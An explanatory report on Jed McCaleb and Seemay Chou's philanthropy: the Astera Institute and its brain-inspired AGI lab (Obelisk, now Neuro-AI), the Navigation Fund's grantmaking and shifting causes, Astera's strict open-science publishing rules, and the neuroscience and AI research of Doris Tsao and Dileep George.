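# Jed McCaleb's philanthropy: the Astera Institute, Obelisk and the Navigation Fund

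## McCaleb's fortune and the founding of Astera and Obelisk, to 2023

Jed McCaleb is an American programmer and entrepreneur who made several billion dollars in cryptocurrency. He is giving most of it away with Seemay Chou, a biologist and former professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The money goes mainly through the Astera Institute, a research foundation the pair started in 2020, and the Navigation Fund, which makes grants to charities. Astera also runs a laboratory, long called Obelisk, that tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks about as well as people can. McCaleb was funding AI safety years before he had an AGI laboratory. That work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making their goals match what people intend.

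His first success was eDonkey2000, a file-sharing program he released in 2000. At its peak, the network had more than four million users at a time. It ended in 2006, when his company agreed to stop distributing the software and pay the American record industry $30 million. He then launched Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, at a web address he had bought for trading *Magic: The Gathering* cards. He sold it in February 2011 but kept a minority stake until it collapsed three years later. In 2011 he also began work on Ripple, a payment network whose members confirm transactions by agreeing among themselves, without the heavy computation ("mining") that bitcoin needs. He left Ripple in 2013 and the next year co-founded Stellar, a network for sending money across borders.

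Forbes put the resulting fortune at about $3.9 billion in March 2026, in an article that QOSHE reposted as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026). McCaleb told the magazine that crypto had been "in some sense, a big detour" from the AI work he had wanted to do all along. Evidence from the time supports his recollection.

### An early gift to AI safety

In January 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on AI safety, announced a donation from McCaleb in XRP, Ripple's currency. MIRI (2014) wrote that it was the largest single donation in the institute's history at the exchange rate of the day. Together with a recent fundraiser, the donation would let the institute begin hiring a full-time research team.

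MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives the amount as $525,000. Over the same twelve months, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. McCaleb's gift was nearly a third of everything MIRI raised. Its dollar value is approximate because XRP's price moved so much, but if anything the figure is too low. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000, and at those prices the whole gift would have been worth about $900,000.

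McCaleb gave his reasons in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for one of MIRI's winter fundraisers. He expected human-level AI much sooner than people had imagined, thought it could turn out very well or very badly, and wanted systems that reliably pursue goals in line with human values. He also liked that MIRI had no duty to make a profit, which he thought would make its research safer and more neutral. He later set up Obelisk on the same principle.

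None of this makes him one of the big funders of AI safety. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, last updated in April 2026, lists $773,137 in total from him, including any matching funds, compared with $15.9 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It also lists him among people who gave at least $500 in the previous five years, so he kept giving after founding Astera. Before he founded it, he had also become a donor to OpenAI, in February 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit trying to build AGI.

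### Astera and the organisations around it

Astera received contributions of $353 million in 2020, $1.32 billion in 2021 and $131 million in 2022, then nothing in the next two years, according to tax filings on ProPublica's *Astera Institute* page. The summaries do not include the donor's name, though Forbes describes Astera as McCaleb's nonprofit and the channel for his crypto wealth. McCaleb is its unpaid president. The institute had $2.62 billion in assets at the end of 2024.

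Astera spent very little of this at first. Its expenses in 2022 were $33.3 million, of which Intellispect, which republishes nonprofit filings, lists $2.2 million as staff wages and nothing as grants. AGI was one of several interests. The activity Astera described to the tax authorities that year was a study of possible anti-ageing treatments, and its best-paid contractor was the Buck Institute for Research on Aging.

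Astera's *Leadership* page describes how McCaleb and Chou now divide the work, but gives no founding dates for the Navigation Fund or for Arcadia Science, Chou's research organisation. Vast, a business separate from the philanthropy, takes up several days of McCaleb's week.

| Organisation | Founded | Purpose | Legal form | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astera Institute | 2020 | Does its own research and funds open science (work released for anyone to read and reuse) | Nonprofit private foundation | McCaleb (neuroscience and AGI) and Chou (foundation) |
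| Obelisk, now Neuro-AI | 2020, by Astera's account | AGI research that draws on neuroscience | Part of Astera | McCaleb, with Dileep George as head of AI research |
| Navigation Fund | – | Grants to charities | Charity | Chou, as chair |
| Arcadia Science | – | Biology research | – | Chou, as chief executive |
| Vast | 2021 | Commercial space stations | Company | McCaleb, as founder and chairman |

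### What Obelisk set out to do

Astera (2025) dates Obelisk's research to the institute's founding in 2020. The tax filings suggest that a proper laboratory came later, because nobody with an AGI title appears in them until 2022. They are not conclusive, since they list only the best-paid staff. The 2022 list includes Randall O'Reilly as "Chief AGI Scientist", on a salary of about $346,000. O'Reilly is a professor at the University of California, Davis, who builds computer models of how different parts of the brain learn. The engineers Andrew Richardson, Michael Barron and Erdal Tuleu are on the same list. Gary Miguel, who had led engineering teams at Google and Microsoft, first appears on the 2023 list and went on to run Obelisk's engineering.

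An earlier version of Astera's *Team* page lists McCaleb as chief executive of the Obelisk laboratory. The group was small, and the commitment of over $1 billion that McCaleb (2026) described in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* was still years away.

Most leading AI laboratories build on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. On its *AGI Program* page, Astera proposes to support work outside that mainstream, arguing that safe AGI will need a variety of approaches. The page lists three research questions for Obelisk, all about things brains do well. It is undated, but the questions probably date from the early years, because they also appear in an old job advertisement that places the laboratory in Berkeley, where Astera had its address in 2022, rather than Emeryville, its later home.

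The first question is how an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) keeps adapting as those surroundings change. A person who moves house learns where the new light switches are without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. Neural networks are worse at this, because training on a new task can erase what they learned from an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Astera advertised for people who could work on it.

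Obelisk also studied how to assign credit when rewards are sparse, meaning how an agent can work out which of hundreds of steps earned a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so if rewards are very rare it has almost nothing to learn from. EleutherAI, an AI research group with no part in Obelisk, ran into this problem when it tried to train an agent to chop wood in Minetest, an open-source block-building game engine that Obelisk also used. The agent acted at random and almost never broke a block that earned a reward. To make progress, the researchers had to hold down the "dig" control for the agent and give it extra rewards along the way, such as for getting close to a tree.

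The last question is how higher-level planning arises. The best illustration is a later experiment in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025). The agent starts in the open in a simple grid world, surrounded by zombies, and loses points whenever one touches it. It has a single block that it can use once, either to kill one zombie or to break down one door. One door has a cow behind it, which is no help, and the other has "angels", which kill zombies on contact. The right move is to ignore the nearest zombie and let the angels out.

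This tests planning because the agent had met zombies, angels and the special block in training, but never all three in the same level, so it could not have memorised the trick. Before its one real attempt, it rehearsed three times inside a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings work. It rarely opened the angels' door in the first rehearsal, but did so much more often in the later ones.

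The researchers also tested whether the rehearsals drove the agent's choice by changing the reward it saw in them. They ran these rehearsals in the game simulator, which they could control directly. When the agent saw the normal reward for each zombie an angel killed, it opened the right door in 86% of real attempts. This fell to 61% with no reward and 25% with a penalty.

This is decent evidence that the agent used what it had rehearsed, though a quarter of the time it opened the door even after being punished for doing so in rehearsal, which looks like habit. Its scores also levelled off well below the maximum, which the team found was due in large part to errors in the world model. A deeper limit is that the researchers decided in advance that the agent would rehearse, how many times and for how long. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use planning that has been built in for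 it, but leaves open Obelisk's question of how planning arises in the first place.

### Working without funders or deadlines

To measure progress, Obelisk built reinforcement-learning tasks on which people do much better than the best AI systems. This is a sensible way to avoid working on problems that AI has already solved. But Astera's page lists neither the tasks nor any scores, so outsiders could not use it to judge the laboratory's progress.

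Astera says the team was under no pressure to raise money, turn a profit or publish results. The job advertisement gives this as a reason to join, saying that without outside funding there was no need to chase trends or make products. The team had its own cluster of Nvidia chips. Although Astera generally believes in openness, it also said it would weigh the safety implications before releasing code or results, which gave the researchers a second reason to keep their work private.

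The public record of those years is thin as a result. One source is the curriculum vitae of McKee (2026), a researcher who came to Obelisk in 2022 from O'Reilly's group at Davis. Until 2024 he tested spiking neural networks, whose units fire in brief pulses as brain cells do, and reproduced the results of two existing reinforcement-learning systems, MuZero and Dreamer V2. He lists no preprints between October 2022 and December 2024, then several in quick succession on memory, exploration and planning. This is consistent with a group that spent its first years trying things out, though it covers only one researcher's work.

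Astera has since dropped the name Obelisk, but its *Neuro-AI* page, which describes the division that took over Obelisk's work, repeats the three questions word for word. O'Reilly and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, are now among the fellows Astera supports to pursue their own projects.

### The investment in Imbue

McCaleb also invested in AGI outside Obelisk. In 2022 he made the largest investment in a $20 million funding round for Generally Intelligent, a start-up building AI agents whose founders he had known for years, according to the Forbes reporters Konrad and Cai. *Introducing Generally Intelligent*, the launch post from the company, now called Imbue, says that McCaleb and its other backers had committed more than $100 million in future funding, partly tied to technical milestones.

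A year later, on 7 September 2023 (the date given by its law firm, Wilson Sonsini), Generally Intelligent renamed itself Imbue and announced that it had raised a larger sum, $200 million, at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Astera led the round, as its law firm, Latham & Watkins, confirms in *Latham Advises Astera Institute on Investment in Imbue* (2023). Nvidia and several technology founders also took part. Imbue did not say how much of the $200 million came from Astera.

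Astera's general reason for investing in start-ups is that, unlike grants, investments sometimes return money that can then fund something else. McCaleb told Konrad and Cai that he wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run. He also said that a demonstration had won him over because it went against 99% of the research he was seeing at other laboratories.

That is a little hard to reconcile with the company's plans. Imbue said it was training its own very large language models, with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its emphasis on reasoning and agents was more distinctive in 2023 than it would be now, but Imbue's work was much closer to what the leading laboratories were doing than anything at Obelisk was. Several investors told Forbes anonymously that they doubted the team had the credentials to run a serious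 AI laboratory.

In 2025, McCaleb and Chou signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In their pledge letter, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb* (Chou and McCaleb, 2025), they say they intend to give away the vast majority of theirs while they are alive. They want to fund ideas that "have no other home", the kind that get stuck between market and government or "between consensus and heresy". Obelisk fits that description well, since few investors would pay for a laboratory with no product and no duty to publish. Imbue is a weaker fit because Nvidia also invested in the same round.

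## The Navigation Fund and the move of open science to Astera, 2023 to 2026

Astera mostly hires its own researchers or invests in companies, because it has found that technical teams work best when they operate like start-ups. That approach is of little use for improving the lives of farm animals or reducing the number of people in American prisons. Charities already work on those problems and mainly need money, which is probably why McCaleb funded a second organization, the Navigation Fund, to make grants to them. The fund launched publicly in November 2023. It also advises other donors and pools their money with its own.

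The two organizations share people. Chou chairs the fund's board, and O'Reilly, Obelisk's chief AGI scientist, sat on it until July 2024, according to Grantable, a database of grantmakers. Grantable does not list McCaleb as a board member. Chou spent about an hour and a half a week on the fund in 2024, while its president, David Coman-Hidy, worked full time.

### Where the fund's money comes from and goes

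The fund's legal name is Navigation Charitable Fund. Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, also gives the name Further Future Foundation and dates the organisation to 2022. In 2023 the fund received $1.309 billion from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts accounts that let donors give money now and recommend recipients later. McCaleb's money very probably came through one of these accounts, although only the community foundation is listed as a donor.

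Unlike Astera, the fund is a public charity, as Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund* records. Federal tax law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their investment assets on charitable purposes each year, but sets no such minimum for public charities. In 2024 the fund gave away $35.1 million, which was only 2.7% of its $1.29 billion in assets but more than eight times what it had given the year before.

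By February 2026, The Navigation Fund said it was granting over $60 million a year. Both figures could be right, since giving was rising fast in 2024 and the higher figure may include money the fund directs on behalf of other donors.

It is hard to tell from the filings who ends up with the money. For 2023 the fund described grants to 36 charities: 17 working on farm animals, 14 on criminal justice and five on climate change, but Cause IQ lists only two direct recipients. Food System Innovations received $2.375 million, exactly what the fund said it spent on farm animals and climate combined. Vanguard Charitable, another host of donors' accounts, received $1.75 million for criminal justice reform. Evidently the fund paid intermediaries, which passed the money on. It continued to do this as its giving grew. Impala's *NAVIGATION CHARITABLE FUND* shows 44% of its grant money going to Vanguard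 Charitable and 42% to Humane America Animal Foundation in California.

### From safe AI to digital sentience

The fund originally listed AI among its causes, later changed what it meant by AI, and then removed it from the list. The table shows the list at three dates. The middle column comes from a 2025 description of the fund in Research Connect, a funding directory.

| Cause | Launch, 2023 | Mid-2025 | February 2026 |
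|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open science | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe AI | Yes | No | No |
| Digital sentience | No | Yes | No |

Granted AI, a search site for grants, still lists "AI Safety and Governance" funding from the fund. But the listing reproduces the fund's own description of its grants, which mentions no AI programme. The closest item is work on nuclear safety through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy.

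The fund originally planned to give $20 million a year to AI safety. A hiring post from its launch in 2023 advertised for someone to lead the distribution of "$20M annually for AI safety". *The Navigation Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, once gave $20 million as the yearly target for all causes together, though an editor seems to have removed the sentence since. The hiring post is the better evidence because it dates from the launch and the encyclopedia entry cites it.

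The fund seems to have made few AI safety grants, if any. Its account of its 2023 grants includes nothing on AI. The programme officers listed in its 2024 filing covered criminal justice, farm animals and open science, although the list is incomplete, since it names nobody for climate either. The fund also could not have made $20 million of AI safety grants that year, because more than half of the money went to Humane America and New York University. No AI safety grant from the fund is visible in either year, though a smaller one could have passed through Vanguard Charitable without leaving a trace. By mid-2025 the fund had dropped the cause.

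A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders does not include the Navigation Fund. It covers eleven funders, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $400 million in 2025, to some that give a few million dollars a year. The omission suggests that people looking for AI safety money in 2026 had no reason to think of the fund. It is weak evidence by itself, because the compiler relied on public information and best guesses, and also left out Astera, which pays for AI safety research through its own programmes.

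The fund's visible AI grants were for work on whether people could wrong AI systems, whereas AI safety is mostly about protecting people from AI. In May 2024 the fund gave $5 million to endow New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies the consciousness and the moral, legal and political status of animals and AI systems. Polaris Ventures, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, added $1 million. Grantable's *Open Science Grants* lists one other related payment that year, $47,000 to a public relations firm for the logistics of a project on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. This work has at least as much in common with the fund's work on farm animals as with AI safety.

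In May 2025 Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview hosted with the fund and Macroscopic. Freitas-Groff had long thought the field of digital sentience was seriously overlooked, but he saw interest growing. In the model card for Anthropic's Claude 4, 22 of the 123 pages dealt with whether the model might matter morally. The consortium offered research fellowships of one to two years, stipends for people moving into the field, and money for applied projects.

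Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* named the small number of people working on digital sentience as the main bottleneck. It invited research into which features are associated with sentience, how far AI systems have them, and what would make a conscious system's experiences good or bad. Longview preferred applicants who understood how the subject relates to existential risk from AI.

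The fund has transferred this work to Astera, according to a note on Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Open science also moved to Astera, which left the fund with the three causes furthest from Astera's own research.

### Open science moves to Astera

For a while, both Astera and the Navigation Fund supported open science. In 2024, Astera had an open science fellowship that offered a year's salary and up to $350,000 for new ways to help researchers share knowledge, according to Polka's (2024) mailing-list post, *Astera Open Science Fellowship deadline July 25*. A year later, the Navigation Fund ran its own call, offering up to $500,000 for AI tools that would make science more efficient and transparent.

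The fund then closed its programme to new proposals and told applicants that the work would continue at Astera. It did so between July 2025, when the AI call ended, and February 2026, when open science was missing from its homepage. Combining the programmes made sense because they funded similar things and Astera could also test new ways of publishing with its own researchers. The fund kept its own publishing standards, so scientists it funds must still share results immediately under an open licence.

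### Astera's rules on publishing

Astera adopted its Open Science Policy in May 2025, according to SPARC's *Funders Roll Out Next Gen Open Policies*, and published the current, third version on 10 December (Astera, 2025). The policy requires researchers to release their work as soon as somebody else could use it. If they mention a finding in public or in a written report to Astera, the data and code behind it must be public by then.

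The work must also be legally and practically reusable. Code carries the MIT licence or a more open one, text carries a licence that requires only credit (CC BY), and researchers waive all their rights over data. They deposit everything where people and machines can find it, such as GitHub for code, Zenodo for data and bioRxiv for papers. They name Astera as their employer or funder and keep a shared spreadsheet of everything they release.

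Most funders of open science would accept all of that. The bans are more radical. Astera does not let its researchers:

- use its money or their working time to help produce a journal article, even if they are not authors;
- name Astera as their affiliation on a journal article;
- hold results back to suit a journal;
- pay publication fees from Astera's money;
- do research meant to satisfy a journal's reviewers and editors.

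The last ban targets a common academic practice in which anonymous reviewers ask for more experiments before approving a paper. Other large funders have much looser rules. The Gates Foundation, which used to spend about $6 million a year on journal fees, no longer pays them and relies on preprints, papers that scientists post online without waiting for a journal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also requires preprints. Scientists funded by either can still send the same work to a journal afterwards.

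Astera's rules cover employees, grantees, contractors and collaborators, but they are somewhat flexible. An outside collaborator can cite what Astera's researchers have released and write a journal article about it. Astera will discuss individual cases where privacy or security is at stake. According to Astera's *Residency* page, people with potentially commercial projects can negotiate their terms when they apply. It is odd that someone hoping to start a company can ask for an exception to openness when a young academic who needs a journal article to get a job cannot.

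### The argument over journals

Chou (2025) argues for the ban in *Scientific Publishing*. Because journals favor tidy stories, scientists leave out failed experiments and reorder events. Rejected papers go to another journal, and this cycle can keep results private for a year or more. Scientists worldwide pay journals between $10 billion and $25 billion a year. Chou had already tried working without journals at Arcadia Science, where she says researchers became more creative and collaborative and got better reviews faster.

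Chou admits that nothing is ready to replace journals, but she argues that scientists will not build a replacement while they can fall back on journals, so a funder has to take that option away. That is a coherent reason for an experiment, but it puts Astera's researchers at a disadvantage because they have to give up journals before a replacement exists.

The most obvious drawback is the risk to researchers' careers. Universities hire and promote largely on journal articles, and Astera says it puts impact ahead of anyone's career. It accepts that some people will not want to work there. It also suggests that fears about careers are overblown, citing evidence that when one team "scoops" another by publishing first, the second team's paper still gets 44% of the pair's combined citations. This is reassuring about releasing results early, but it is little help to a researcher who has no journal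 articles to show a hiring committee.

When Astera presented the rules, some of its researchers also worried about losing visibility, feedback and credibility. Astera offers to pay for conference travel and recommends services that organise open reviews of preprints. Chou's favourite example of open review is the response to a 2023 study's claim of a room-temperature superconductor. In less than a month, other scientists criticised the study online and countered it with several of their own. But the claim would have transformed electronics if true, so many scientists were willing to test it. Most papers attract much less interest, and a journal editor at least makes sure that somebody reads them closely.

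Some advocates of open science worry more broadly about its priorities. In *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Strasser (2026), a longtime funder and toolmaker in the field, agrees with the biologist Casey Greene that open science goes wrong when it is "open first, science second". Strasser was not writing about Astera, but *Impact through openness*, by Astera's head of open science, Prachee Avasthi, in effect replies that openness and good science cannot be separated, because rigour is whatever "survives reuse, replication, and scrutiny over time". That is true of work that people do reuse and scrutinise. Openness also lets readers check other work for mistakes, but it gives them no particular reason to do so.

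### The Hidden Science Competition

Astera has since tested how many scientists want to publish this way. It first held an essay competition on how science works. *What Scientists Said* (Chou, 2026) reports that nearly 200 scientists posted their essays openly. Many wrote about useful work that is never published. In July 2026, Astera followed up with the Hidden Science Competition, which offered graduate researchers in the life sciences $10,000 for publishing such work outside journals. Each needed a letter of permission from their supervisor.

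Twelve people applied to Astera's *Hidden Science Competition*, and Astera gave awards to all ten it considered eligible. Twelve is not many for $10,000 and a one-page proposal, though the rules limited entry to people within about a year of finishing their degree. About a dozen more contacted Astera but decided not to apply. Astera's explanation is that many researchers hold on to unpublished results in the hope of including them in a later journal article, and that supervisors and collaborators can be reluctant too.

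The winning projects are examples of what journals miss. Faisal Alkhaldi published the complete sequence of a DNA "ladder", a standard product that laboratories use to measure the length of DNA fragments. Galen Chuang wrote up a failed attempt to model a puzzling result about cells in the visual system. Riley Leff had measured photosynthesis on the coast of Virginia, where rising seas are turning forest into marsh. While preparing the data for release, Leff realised that some of what looked like leaves opening their pores was the instrument adjusting itself between measurements. Leff then rewrote the claims.

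Astera takes Leff's case as evidence that preparing work for release improves it. Preparing a journal article might well have had the same effect, but this dataset was not going to be published in a journal, so without the competition the data might have stayed unreleased and the mistake unnoticed.

The competition also exposed a practical weakness in the policy. bioRxiv or arXiv, the main preprint servers in biology and physics, declined or delayed several winners' manuscripts, sometimes because they were out of scope. Zenodo and GitHub were reliable, but few scientists browse these file repositories for new findings. Astera is building its own platform, The Stacks.

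### Residents, proteins and the National Science Foundation

Astera backs outsiders mainly through its residency. Astera's *First Residency Cohort* (2024) described a plan to bring about 20 people to Emeryville for a year to build "public goods", which anyone can use and which investors therefore tend not to fund. The programme now lasts 12 to 18 months. Residents receive a salary of $125,000 to $250,000, a project budget of up to $2 million and access to a large cluster of Nvidia chips.

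Seven residents joined Astera in its third cohort in autumn 2026. One of them, Miles Segal, wants to make simple custom chips for a couple of hundred dollars and post them to customers within days. Another, Matt Akamatsu, is building software that lets researchers share single claims and pieces of evidence long before they have a full paper. According to Astera, government staff already use an earlier resident's model of fusion power costs when they recommend what to fund.

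Radial, Astera's life-sciences division, has made the largest investment in working without journals, committing $5 million to the DiffUse project in 2025. Biologists often study a protein by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. The sharp spots in the resulting pattern give the protein's average shape, and most researchers have treated the faint haze between them as noise. DiffUse aims to find out whether the haze shows how proteins move. This matters for medicine because a drug may work by binding to a protein while it is in a shape it takes only briefly.

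After a year and $4.3 million, the team had shown that the signal is reproducible across different detectors, X-ray beams and facilities. It has not yet shown that the data can predict how a mutation or drug will change what a protein does, which is the project's real aim. Radial has renamed the project Prism, added a second imaging method and committed another $20 million over three years.

DiffUse included academics from several universities, who agreed at the outset to publish outside journals. They have kept to that, but the team often did not know where or when to release things, so Radial hired a data steward and is hiring a science writer. Astera's main lesson was to recruit people who already share its aims. Because the participants had accepted the rules in advance, the project provides little evidence of how those rules would suit other scientists.

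The US government may provide a larger trial. On 22 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it would spend $380 million on a network of automated laboratories, divided among 20 recipients. Astera will add up to $20 million and advise the recipients on releasing their data quickly and in machine-readable form. In *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*, Moss (2026) describes this as Astera's first direct partnership with the federal government. Astera's rules prohibit the use of its contribution for journal articles, but Moss mentions no such condition on the NSF's $380 million.

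## The billion-dollar programme in brain-inspired AI, 2026

Obelisk had been a small laboratory for about five years when Astera decided to give it far more money. In December 2025 Astera hired Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist from the University of California, Berkeley, to start a brain research programme. Two months later it hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead the AGI work. George has spent his career building AI from ideas about the brain. He brought Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, a longtime collaborator from DeepMind, as research lead.

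Astera reorganised at the same time. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) narrowed the institute's interests to intelligence and the life sciences, and put leaders with roughly the powers of a chief executive in charge of the technical divisions. Astera's *The future, faster* lists three divisions: Neuro-AI, Radial and the Foundation. The Foundation handles money and administration for the other two and runs the residency.

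The name Obelisk disappeared during these changes. In December 2025 it still meant only the AGI laboratory. By February Astera was using it in a job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, for neuroscience, AGI and AI safety together. In March Astera's *Neuro & AGI* page covered the same three efforts under a new title. Astera has since settled on Neuro-AI, though it has also used that name for George's team alone.

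### The money

Each appointment came with a funding commitment. Astera promised more than $600 million over ten years for Tsao's neuroscience, and McCaleb then promised more than $1 billion over ten years for AGI. Forbes, in the article that QOSHE reposted, treats the $600 million as separate from the $1 billion. Together they make $1.6 billion, about 60% of Astera's assets at the end of 2024. That is about $160 million a year, nearly five times Astera's total spending in 2022.

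Spending may start lower. When Astera advertised for a chief operations officer for its neuroscience division, it described Obelisk as a programme of $50 million to $100 million a year. That range would fit the $600 million commitment alone, or both commitments if spending rises later. These figures are commitments, and tax filings showing actual spending in 2026 will not appear until 2027 at the earliest.

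### Reading and writing the brain

Tsao's working hypothesis is that the brain builds experience from reusable parts, much as a language builds sentences from words. To test it, her division will record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, looking for the parts and the rules that combine them. It will then try to write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether they produce the predicted perception. Writing is the stricter test, because recordings can only show that activity accompanies an experience, not that it causes it.

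The first subjects are mice. Forbes describes plans to record their neurons through small brain implants as they find their way through a maze, and to study monkeys and people later. Astera has advertised for someone to lead studies that record from single neurons in brain-surgery patients during tasks on language, mathematics, perception and working memory. Writing experiences into people is a distant goal. Astera's *Neuro* page mentions restoring lost sight or movement, and the division's entry in *Thank You to Our Sponsors*, a page for the CCN conference, mentions the "merging of biological and artificial minds".

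George's team is supposed to turn what Tsao finds into AI designs and send questions back. For example, Tsao's division studies how the brain keeps track of what an object is separately from where it is. George's team could build a world model with the same separation and see whether it learns faster.

Astera calls running such models in the real world the sharpest possible test of its theories of the brain, which seems too strong. An AI system can work well for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain, as transformers do, so engineering success would be weak evidence that the neuroscience was right.

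Tsao's best-known result is an example of reading a neural code. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) studied cells in macaque monkeys that respond strongly to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers. Half of these captured shape, such as the width of the face, and half captured appearance, such as skin texture (Olena, *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*). The researchers generated 2,000 faces this way and recorded how the cells responded.

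Each cell's firing rate turned out to be proportional to *c* · *f*, where *f* is the list of 50 numbers for a face and *c* is the cell's preferred direction, given as a weight for each number. To calculate *c* · *f*, you multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. A cell whose preferred direction is hairline width responds to a change in the hairline but not to a change in the nose. Two very different faces produce the same response in a cell if their totals are the same.

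This makes it possible to work backward from the cells' responses to the face. Each cell provides one equation about the face, and the team had 205 cells (106 in one area and 99 in another) for 50 unknowns. The reconstructed faces were almost indistinguishable from those the monkeys saw, according to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*.

Press coverage said that Tsao had "cracked" the code for faces. Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed this in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They wrote that researchers had long thought groups of neurons encode faces together, so the rival theory of one neuron per face was a straw man.

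Tsao's later work also complicates this account. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (March 2026) reported that for about the first tenth of a second, face cells use a general code that helps to detect a face. Then, within 20 milliseconds, they switch to one for telling faces apart. In one area, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning.

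The researchers' comparison network, a standard image recogniser, does not do this because its units keep one fixed direction. The finding matters for Astera's plan because anyone writing a face into the brain may have to get the timing right as well as the pattern. The study came from Tsao's university laboratories, so it shows the expertise Astera has hired but is not Astera's own work.

### Breaking CAPTCHAs from a few letters

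George and Lázaro-Gredilla worked together at Vicarious, an AI company George co-founded and Alphabet later acquired. In 2017 Vicarious researchers published a vision model that could read text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots.

Most neural networks for vision start with few assumptions and learn from huge numbers of images, but the Vicarious model started with assumptions taken from neuroscience. It treated an object's outline separately from its surface, and objects separately from their background. Connections between neighbouring parts of an outline let it bend and stretch without breaking. The model could therefore learn individual letters and then recognise them in a crowded, distorted string it had never seen.

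Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken once a machine can solve 1% of its puzzles. According to GI-Radar, a German computing site, the model had trained on five clean examples of each character for reCAPTCHA. A conventional network reached 89.9%, but needed 2.3 million training images.

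Conventional networks also did badly when the researchers slightly changed the spacing between letters, while the Vicarious model coped. This is still the best evidence that George's approach can learn from less data. But letters suit a model that relies mainly on outlines, and its designers had built much of the knowledge into its structure. The result does not show how well the method would work where nobody knows in advance what structure to build in.

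### Telling identical places apart

George and Lázaro-Gredilla's next idea, the clone-structured cognitive graph, is more general. Many situations look the same but call for different actions, like identical hotel corridors on different floors. The graph is a map that separates such places by how the agent reached them.

An agent in a small maze starts in a red room half the time and a blue room the other half. The red room leads to a white room and then to some cheese. The blue room leads to an identical white room and then to a dead end. The maze is adapted from an example in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021).

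Suppose it keeps a single entry for "white". It learns that white leads to cheese half the time, so it gives the journey red–white–cheese a probability of ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼. It gives red–white–dead end the same probability, although that journey never happens.

A clone-structured graph instead has several hidden copies, or clones, of each observation. White₁ and white₂ look the same to the agent, but each has its own links to what comes next. The links start out more or less random, and learning repeats two steps:

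1. Estimate which clone the agent was probably in at each moment, given everything it saw before and after.
2. Adjust the links to fit those estimates.

If this goes well, white₁ ends up following red and leading to cheese, and white₂ ends up following blue and leading to the dead end. Red–white–cheese now gets its correct probability, ½ × 1 × 1 = ½, and the impossible journey gets zero. In general, if *x* stands for what the agent sees and *z* for the clones:

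P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(z₁) P(z₂ | z₁) … P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁)

The sum runs over every chain of clones that matches what the agent saw. The full model also includes the agent's actions, which makes planning possible. The agent fixes its present clone and its goal, works forward to find how soon it could reach the goal, then works backward to recover the moves.

George and colleagues tried this in a room with 48 places but only four colours, so each colour appeared in 12 places on average. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model recovered the layout of the room. It could also join two overlapping rooms into one map after exploring each separately. In a larger room that looked the same everywhere except near the walls, it confused a few places in the middle.

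The results are elegant, but 50,000 steps is about a thousand visits to each place, so they do not show learning from little data. The original method also needs a fixed list of possible observations, which a camera does not provide. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution, a version that learns from images. It recovered the maps of four small grid worlds in which each place showed a handwritten digit, drawn differently on every visit. The researchers still had to choose the number of clones in advance. None of them works at Astera, so at least one outside group thinks the idea is worth developing.

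### Planning at more than one level

At Astera, Lázaro-Gredilla leads work on world models with "hierarchical latent variables". A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly, such as which of the two white rooms it is in. In a hierarchy, the lower levels track details and the higher ones summarise them, perhaps as "in the kitchen" or "on the way to the airport".

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives two reasons why this should help with long plans. Small prediction errors build up over many steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with four moves available at each step has 4²⁰ plans of 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. If a higher level first picks waypoints that divide the journey into four stretches of five steps, there are only 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 short routes to check, plus the choice of waypoints.

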